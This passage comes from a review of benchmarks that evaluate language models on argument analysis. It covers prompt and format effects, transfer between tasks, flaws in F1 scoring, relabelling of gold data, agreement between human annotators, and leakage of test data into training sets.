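Random labels can raise a score. Qwen failed to finish 76 per cent of the quality items, yet its quality score rose from 0.394 to 0.430. If two answers are equally common, always giving the same one yields a macro F1 of 0.33, while random guessing yields 0.50. Qwen gained most on two tasks where its direct answers had scored well below random guessing. On deciding whether a claim needs revision, for example, it rose from 0.27 to 0.48. Its average over the other seven quality tasks fell slightly.

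The token limits probably distorted some direct answers as well. Without a chain-of-thought prompt, a model had 32 tokens for most tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which normally reasons at length before answering, could rarely have finished within that limit. This may be why the larger DeepSeek model scored only 0.29 on reasoning with a zero-shot prompt, and why a chain-of-thought prompt raised its perspective score from 0.36 to 0.48.

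*ArgBench* therefore gives good evidence that a few examples help strong models with many tasks, but very little evidence that reasoning makes them worse at analysing arguments. In the earlier stance tests, chain-of-thought helped the largest Llama models on UKP and hurt them on Args.me, while voting over several prompts helped on both. *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification* (2026) notes that the effect of chain-of-thought depends on the size of the model and the task. These results are all weak evidence about current models that can reason for thousands of tokens before they answer.

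### The same task in different formats

In an earlier experiment, De Wynter and Yuan (2023) varied the form of the answer but kept the instructions the same. *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on peer reviews of scientific papers and the replies from the papers' authors. The models had to find the arguments in each text and match each of the reviewer's arguments to the reply that addressed it.

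The idea was that a model should be able to find an argument it understands, whatever notation the answer uses. In the passage about the charge, sentences 2 to 5 form one argument. If the input had line numbers, a model could answer "(2) 3 4 5", with brackets around the line where the argument begins. With BIO labels, the same answer was "O B I I I". A model could also copy out the four sentences. In the most abstract version, the model received a graph of each sentence's meaning instead of the text and had to return BIO labels.

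GPT-4 did best with numbered lines, which gave it an F1 of 70.6 out of 100 for finding arguments, compared with 64.5 when it had to copy the text. The difference was much larger for GPT-3, which scored 62.0 with numbers and 39.9 with copying. The best earlier system, which had been trained for the task, scored 72.4. Scores on this task fell as the formats became more abstract but stayed above chance. On matching arguments to replies, GPT-4 scored 53.8, compared with the previous best of 39.9. But when it had to answer with a table of zeros and ones, it scored 9.9, below the 14 expected from guessing.

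Chain-of-thought prompts made GPT-4 much less sensitive to the format. They helped with BIO labels but lowered the score with numbered lines by about 3 points. Without chain-of-thought prompts, both models did best with four solved examples and got worse with more.

The drop between formats shows that a single score can badly misrepresent what a model can do. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models were not reasoning about the arguments, but the formats also require different amounts of clerical work. To give line numbers for unnumbered text, a model has to count the lines. To fill in a table for a review of 20 lines and a reply of 30, it has to write 600 digits in the right order. People would also make more mistakes in these formats, even if they understood the arguments.

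The interpretation also means that no result could have counted in the models' favour. The researchers took changes in scores between formats as a sign that the models did not understand the task. When chain-of-thought kept the results stable, they attributed the stability to the fixed template of the steps and again saw no evidence of reasoning. The evidence for stability is weak, because the statistical tests only found no significant difference, which does not show that the results were equal.

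Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with 2026 models. The closest study is *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026), which compared output formats using four newer open models on tasks such as finding names and grammatical errors. The models did badly when they had to give the position of each name by counting characters. Llama-3.3-70b scored 28 this way, compared with 83 when it copied the text and put tags around the names. Adding position numbers to the input raised its score from 28 to 70, and the four models gained between 24 and 52 points.

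The format had an even larger effect on finding a person's name in a sentence, a task that involves no argument. Much of the drop that de Wynter and Yuan found therefore probably came from counting and keeping track of positions. Semin and colleagues also let a small Qwen model reason before answering. This could help, sometimes because the model numbered the characters itself, but some answers hit the token limit before they were complete, as in *ArgBench*.

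### Writing arguments and analysing them

GPT-4.1 scored 0.865 on generation and 0.560 on reasoning, but these scores can't be compared to judge whether it writes arguments better than it analyses them, because they use different metrics. The reasoning score is F1, which is based on right and wrong answers, while the generation score is BERTScore, which only measures similarity in meaning to a reference text.

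The generation scores also barely distinguish good models from bad ones. All 33, from eleven models with three prompts each, lie between 0.789 and 0.865. The smaller DeepSeek model had the lowest reasoning score with a zero-shot prompt, 0.226, but still reached 0.789 on generation.

Human ratings separated the models more clearly. Three annotators rated counterarguments that four fine-tuned open models wrote to 50 posts from the forum ChangeMyView, using a scale from 1 to 5. The table columns below show, in order, the ratings for whether the reply was an argument at all, whether it opposed the post, and whether it covered the evidence supplied with the post.

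| Model, fine-tuned on this task | Is an argument | Opposes the post | Covers the evidence | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22b | 3.49 | 3.49 | 2.67 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-32b | 3.23 | 3.19 | 2.65 | 0.821 |
| Mistral-7b | 3.12 | 3.12 | 2.53 | 0.821 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2.25 | 2.47 | 1.98 | 0.791 |

The best and worst models differ by 0.034 in BERTScore but by more than a full point on each of the first two scales. Even the best model's replies averaged between 3 ("partially" argumentative) and 4 ("largely" argumentative).

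The low ratings for covering the evidence are partly due to poor evidence. In the example that the paper reproduces, the post's point is that quoting constitutional amendments can't settle what the law should be, but the evidence supplied with it was about hypochondriacs, heresy and Sartre's idea of bad faith. A good writer would have ignored it, as the model did. However, the model's reply ended with a fallacious appeal to the majority, claiming that an idea that can't win over a majority is not a good idea.

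The ratings show that fluent models can write poor arguments, at least when the models are fairly small. They don't show whether models find writing easier than analysis, and they don't cover GPT-4.1. An earlier study, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Computational Argumentation* (2023), tested both writing and analysis and called the results promising for both, but it had the same problem of comparing different scales. A fairer test would have a model write a counterargument, then ask it which premise the counterargument attacks and whether the attack succeeds. People would judge both the text and the answers.

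### Whether training on one task helps with another

If argument analysis were a single general skill, a model trained on many argument tasks should do well on a new one. *ArgBench* tested this by choosing one target task from each skill and fine-tuning eight open models either on that task or on all the other tasks. Mistral-22b had the best average in both conditions. The table below shows its results alongside those of GPT-4.1, which had no extra training. The last row gives BERTScore and the others give F1.

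| Target task | Mistral-22b, trained on the target | Mistral-22b, trained on the other tasks | GPT-4.1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding components in web texts | 0.270 | 0.167 | 0.212 |
| Judging how similar two arguments are | 0.636 | 0.468 | 0.441 |
| Rating an argument's quality | 0.554 | 0.529 | 0.504 |
| Spotting personal attacks | 0.912 | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Writing counterarguments | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.821 |

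The 0.270 for finding components was the best result of any model. It is much lower than the 0.56 that Elguendouze and colleagues reported on the same collection of web texts, but they scored the label of each word, while this benchmark counts only exact spans.

Mistral's training for this target included the same task on three other kinds of text: student essays, newspaper editorials and court cases. It still did worse than GPT-4.1, which had no extra training. A general skill at finding arguments should have carried over to the target, so Mistral more likely learned where the annotators of those other texts drew boundaries, which helps little when the boundaries follow other rules.

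Spotting personal attacks transferred much better, but two of the other training tasks, rating how controversial and how reasonable a post is, came from the same dataset. The model had therefore practiced on the same kind of forum post, and a post that annotators call stupid is presumably more likely to contain an insult.

The researchers conclude that models generalise poorly across argument tasks, but they compare transfer with training on the target task itself, which is a demanding standard. Training on the other tasks still raised Mistral well above its zero-shot scores, from 0.52 to 0.89 on personal attacks and from 0.34 to 0.53 on rating quality. Some of that gain probably came from learning to give answers in the required form, since four solved examples alone raised the score on personal attacks to 0.82.

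Training did not help every model. On rating quality, Qwen3-32b scored 0.47 with a zero-shot prompt, 0.39 after training on that task and 0.28 after training on the other tasks. Training on the target task therefore does not always give the upper bound that the researchers assume.

Two other studies report successful transfer, and much of the apparent conflict may come from what the trained models were compared with. Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2025), in *ArgInstruct*, found that fine-tuning a model on instructions for argument tasks improved it on both familiar and unfamiliar ones. Tamine, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Complex tasks*, trained Mistral and Llama models on six tasks in mining and judging arguments. The models then did better at writing and retrieving arguments, without training on those tasks. Tamine and colleagues compared the trained models with the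 original ones, as in the more favourable comparison for Mistral above.

In *ArgBench*, training Mistral-22b on a single skill and then on the target task always gave a lower score than training on the target alone. For finding argument components, the model scored 0.194 when first trained on other mining tasks and 0.058 when first trained on writing arguments, compared with 0.270 when trained only on the target.

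*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* reports gains from teaching models to reconstruct arguments, including their unstated premises, before training them on one of seven target tasks. Compared with training on the target task alone, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the warrant task from 86.5 to 90.8 per cent and its F1 on judging legal arguments from 47.2 to 58.5. Both approaches used the same total number of training steps, so the gains did not come from longer training.

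Some of the gains may have little to do with reconstruction. On the warrant task, training first on another model's free-form comments about the same arguments gave 90.2 per cent, almost as good as training on reconstructions. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning about short passages, training on the original arguments alone raised accuracy from 74.1 to 78.3 per cent, and training on the reconstructions raised it only to 79.0. The legal task provides better evidence that reconstruction itself helps. Training on the original arguments gave an F1 of 48.6 and on the comments 51.7, while two older reconstruction datasets gave about 56. A larger Qwen model showed a similar pattern. Learning to spell out how premises lead to a conclusion seems to help with legal arguments, which depend heavily on such steps. Practice on a broad mixture of labelling tasks, however, did not help Mistral with its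 target tasks.

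## Checking the score: unreadable answers, disputed labels and leaked test data

A model may score low because of how the tester read its answers or because reasonable people would dispute the labels, and it may score high because it saw test items in training. Any of these problems can change a score by more than the difference between two rival models.

### When a program can't read the answer

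Testers usually extract a model's label with a program, and they have to decide how to count answers in which it finds no usable label. One study can end up counting them in more than one way. Pietroń and colleagues ran the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, on 2,000 arguments from one of the debate websites in Args.me, using a chain-of-thought prompt. The program could not read 545 of the answers. The paper reports an accuracy of 40.7 per cent and a macro F1 of 0.559 for this run, although the two should nearly match when the labels are as evenly balanced as they are here. The researchers evidently counted the unreadable answers as wrong when calculating accuracy but left them out when calculating F1. The model therefore appears worse than guessing by accuracy but slightly better than guessing by F1.

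A larger anomaly in the same paper is that some F1 scores in its main results are much lower than the scores it gives elsewhere for the same models.

| Model and corpus | F1 in the main results | F1 elsewhere in the paper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, UKP | 0.537 | 0.716 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b, UKP | 0.548 | 0.731 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b, UKP | 0.746 | 0.746 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, UKP | 0.773 | 0.773 | 1.00 |
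| gpt-oss-120b, Args.me | 0.583 | 0.876 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2, Args.me | 0.610 | 0.914 | 0.67 |

For Args.me, the third column is the average of the twelve runs listed in the appendix. GPT-5.2's accuracy on that corpus was 91.9 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.610.

An extra class would explain both ratios. Suppose the scoring program treats "unreadable" as a label of its own. No gold label is ever "unreadable", so the F1 for that class is zero, but it still counts in the average:

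UKP: (F1 for + F1 against + F1 no argument + 0) / 4 = 3/4 of the correct macro F1

Args.me: (F1 for + F1 against + 0) / 3 = 2/3 of the correct macro F1

This mistake is easy to make because the popular Python library scikit-learn, by default, averages over every label that appears in either the gold labels or the model's answers, even if it appears only once.

The paper's appendix supports this inference. On UKP, gpt-oss-20b gave one unreadable answer out of 101,968, and its F1 in the main results is a quarter too low, while gpt-oss-120b gave none and its score is unaffected. With the chain-of-thought prompt on Args.me, two Llama models had nearly the same accuracy, 76.6 and 75.8 per cent, but the first had no unreadable answers and an F1 of 0.764, while the second had two and an F1 of 0.504.

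GPT-5.2's score on UKP did not drop even though the appendix lists unreadable answers for it there, probably because the researchers removed those answers before scoring. Those runs contain slightly fewer items than the others, and in each of them the number of unreadable answers listed is exactly twice the number of missing items. One run on Args.me breaks this pattern, with ten unreadable answers listed but only four items missing. An unreadable answer may therefore have stayed in, and GPT-5.2's F1 did drop on Args.me.

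The reported standard errors, which reflect how much scores vary between datasets, also fit this explanation. On Args.me, gpt-oss-120b gave only one unreadable answer, in the Debatewise data. If that answer added an extra class, cutting the Debatewise F1 by a third and leaving the other two websites' scores unchanged, the standard error would be 0.116, as the paper reports. Without the extra class, it would be about 0.024.

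The anomaly also makes voting look far more useful than it was. In the main results, voting over four prompts raises Llama-3.3-70B's F1 on UKP from 0.537 to 0.747. A vote nearly always produces a readable label, so most of that gain comes from the extra class disappearing. From the correct baseline of 0.716, the gain is 0.031, which matches the rise in accuracy from 72.5 to 75.6 per cent.

A prompt's wording affects how many answers are unreadable. Three of the four ordinary prompts included an instruction to add no commentary. The fourth did not, and it accounted for 482 of the 489 unreadable answers that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave on UKP. A program can also misread an answer without flagging it. The one used here looked for a label at the beginning or end of the text, so it would have recorded "For these reasons, the sentence is against the death penalty" as "for".

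A tester can avoid most of these problems by reporting the number of unreadable answers and setting the list of classes before computing F1. Reporting F1 both with unreadable answers counted as wrong and with them excluded also helps. A large difference between the two scores means that the model often failed to follow the answer format, which is weak evidence of how well it analysed the arguments.

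### When the label may be wrong

Pietroń and colleagues also checked some of the gold labels. An annotator relabelled the 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the UKP label, and marked each one as borderline if people could plausibly label it in more than one way.

| Type of case | Total | New label agrees with GPT-5.2 | New label agrees with neither | Original label kept |
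|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 205 | 83 | 7 | 115 |
| Clear | 237 | 4 | 2 | 231 |
| All | 442 | 87 | 9 | 346 |

The test had about 2,000 sentences, so 442 disagreements give an accuracy of 77.9 per cent. If the 87 answers that the annotator preferred count as correct, accuracy rises to about 82.3 per cent.

That correction can only raise the score, because the annotator did not check the roughly 1,558 sentences on which GPT-5.2 and the original label agreed. Some of those labels must be wrong too, and each one the annotator changed would turn a correct answer into an error. Just 87 such changes, or 5.6 per cent of the agreements, would be enough to cancel the gain.

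The true number of changes is unknown, but the recheck allows a rough estimate. The annotator changed 2.5 per cent of the clear cases. At that rate, about 39 of the agreements would change, leaving accuracy at 80.3 per cent. If a tenth of the agreements were borderline and the annotator changed those as often as the borderline cases in the table, accuracy would be about 77 per cent, slightly below where it started. The researchers suspect that borderline cases are rarer among the agreements, but they acknowledge having little evidence for this and call the recheck a limited pilot.

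The new labels also come from one person, while seven crowd workers produced the originals. On a borderline sentence, another annotator might well have agreed with the crowd workers. The annotator saw only disputed sentences, which could have encouraged them to doubt the original labels. A fairer recheck would use several annotators, include sentences where the model agreed with the original label, and hide which label came from the model.

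In the pilot, the annotator kept the original label in 231 of the 237 clear cases, so over half of GPT-5.2's disagreements with the labels on this topic are probably real mistakes. These mistakes are the ones to study for evidence about reasoning.

### Whether human agreement sets a ceiling

Gemechu and colleagues' use of a kappa of 0.6 as an upper bound for models has a second problem, besides the difference in scale between kappa and F1. A gold label often combines several people's judgments, which can make it more reliable than any one person's judgment.

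Suppose a question has two equally common answers and a kappa of 0.6. Two annotators then agree 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each must be right about 89 per cent of the time:

0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.80

The majority vote of three such annotators is right about 96 per cent of the time. A model that always gave the right answer would match the gold label equally often, while a fourth annotator would match it only 86 per cent of the time. Even if the gold labels came from a single annotator, the model could reach 89 per cent. Real annotators tend to mislabel the same sentences, which makes a majority less reliable than this, but nothing in the calculation limits the model to 0.6.

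*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a collection of reasoning with errors marked by experts. Two reviewers agreed on 82.4 per cent of 204 sentences from arguments about surgery, with a kappa of 0.583. On the 168 sentences where they agreed, the majority vote of a separate group of validators matched their judgement 91.1 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that agreement between the reviewers understates what another expert or a language model could achieve once disputed sentences are dropped. Dropping them also makes the test easier, so testers should report how many they dropped.

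A better human comparison is to take an annotator who did not contribute to the gold labels and score their answers against those labels, using the same metric as for the model. A model can still exceed that score, because a model trained on a corpus can learn its annotators' habits, as the fine-tuned models did on the student essays.

Models often give consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but a model can misread a sentence the same way each time, so its answers still need checking. Pietroń and colleagues put the same questions to their models three times, and most models with more than 8 billion parameters had a kappa above 0.8 between their own runs. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) similarly found that repeated runs of a model agreed on the quality of arguments much more than human annotators did.

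### Scoring against two sets of labels

Some disagreements remain however carefully people annotate. Ramponi and Tonelli (2026), in *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*, describe a competition in which teams had to find 20 types of fallacy in Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. Two experts annotated all 1,440 posts. They met over five rounds to correct oversights but left real differences of interpretation in place. The organisers treated the two sets of labels as equally valid, scored each entry against both on 288 test posts, and averaged the results.

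One post reports an "American study" about a fast-spreading mutation. Both experts marked vagueness and an appeal to authority. The first also marked a hasty generalisation and an evasion of the burden of proof, while the second marked an attempt to cast doubt on something.

| Labels a system gives | F1 against the first expert | F1 against the second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first expert's four | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
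| The second expert's three | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Only the two they share | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| All five | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Human disagreement limits the score here, because a system that gives one list of labels cannot get full marks. The averaging also rewards a system for listing every label that either expert might choose. Some systems instead predicted each expert's labels separately.

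The table below shows selected results for whole posts. Unlike macro F1, micro F1 pools all the labels, so common fallacies dominate it.

| Entry | Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiGRO, run 3 | fine-tuned BERT-type model | 0.564 | 0.334 |
| MALTO, run 2 | fine-tuned BERT-type model | 0.546 | 0.326 |
| UNICA, run 1 | prompted OpenAI model with selected examples | 0.497 | 0.368 |
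| Organisers' better baseline | fine-tuned BERT-type model | 0.448 | 0.197 |
| RBG-AI, run 3 | prompted Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.400 | 0.313 |

The competition ranked entries by micro F1, which put UNICA's prompted model fourth. It came first on macro F1 because it did better on rare fallacies, for which the fine-tuned models had few training examples. According to the organisers' slides, the experts marked loaded language 2,484 times and circular reasoning only 20 times. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that BERT-type models remain very competitive at this task, but which kind of model is better depends on how much the rare fallacies matter.

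The winner of a second task, marking the exact words that contain each fallacy, also depended on the scoring rule. The team PuDy won with a micro F1 of 0.509, ahead of TiGRO's 0.450, when answers got partial credit for naming a broader category that includes the correct fallacy. Without that credit, TiGRO led by 0.421 to 0.320.

Averaging a system's scores against two experts hides the difference between them. A system that scores 0.80 against one expert and 0.40 against the other gets the same average as one that scores 0.60 against both, though the first agrees mainly with one expert. Testers should report both scores, along with the score of one expert against the other. A system's 0.56 is close to human performance if the experts score 0.60 against each other, but well below it if they score 0.85.

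### Whether the model has seen the test

Most of the corpora in these tests were public long before the models were trained. UKP appeared in 2018 and Args.me in 2019, while the models Pietroń and colleagues tested came out between July 2024 and December 2025. Test items that end up in a model's training text can raise its score without improving its reasoning. Researchers call this leakage or data contamination.

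Leakage has happened with other benchmarks. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) notes that C4, a large collection of web text used to train several models, contained test sets copied from the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI also found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and dropped the benchmark from its evaluation.

*WinoWhat* (2025) describes degrees of leakage, from training data that includes text about a benchmark to training data that includes its items with their labels. For UKP, a model's training data could include the original web pages without the annotators' labels. Args.me is more exposed because its labels come from debate websites that sort arguments into for and against. Training on those pages may have exposed a model to the answers even if the corpus itself wasn't in its training data. This may have contributed to the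 higher scores on Args.me, along with the missing third label.

Testers have several ways to look for leakage:

- **Fresh data.** The tester uses items written after the model's training ended. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, mentions a study that did this with new competition problems. For arguments, a tester could annotate a recent debate under the old guidelines. But new items may simply be harder, so it helps to include an older model that could not have seen either set.
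- **Reworded items.** *WinoWhat* paraphrases the sentences of a common-sense test called WinoGrande. A large drop on the paraphrases suggests that the model relied on the original wording. A small drop doesn't rule out leakage, because *Beyond the Black Box* cites experiments in which training on altered test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data of the same kind.
- **Completion.** The tester gives the model the start of an item and checks whether it can supply the rest. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) describes a version that estimates leakage from the share of items a model reproduces exactly or nearly. It needs no access to the model's weights or training data.
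- **Order.** *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) relies on the fact that the order of items in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. A model that finds the published order more probable than nearly all random orders has probably seen the file.

Argument corpora complicate all but the first of these. A paraphrase can turn a clear reason into a vague one and so change the correct label. Changing the item so that the correct answer changes too, as in the mirrored warrant items, works better because a remembered answer is then wrong. Completion works badly on the warrants themselves, because anyone who reads "Less traffic is worth the cost to drivers" can guess that the alternative contains "not". If a corpus keeps sentences in the order of the original essay, even a model that was not trained on the corpus will assign the published order a higher probability.

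A negative result from a contamination test is weak evidence that nothing leaked. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) tested five detection methods on models whose exposure was already known and found limitations and inconsistencies in the methods. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), the signals of contamination can be weak in modern models and can change with small differences in wording. Leakage is hardest to rule out for closed models such as GPT-5.2, whose developers do not disclose the training data.

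Nobody seems to have published a leakage test for UKP, Args.me or the other main argument corpora, so the size of leakage's effect on these scores is unknown. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination, so leakage could exaggerate their lead over smaller ones.

Leakage casts doubt mainly on high scores. When a prompted model finds few of the exact components in the student essays, it has evidently not memorised the annotated files. Mistakes in a corpus offer one more check on high scores. If several new annotators agree that a gold label is plainly wrong, a model that can analyse the sentence correctly should give a different one. If the model keeps reproducing such labels, it was probably trained on them.
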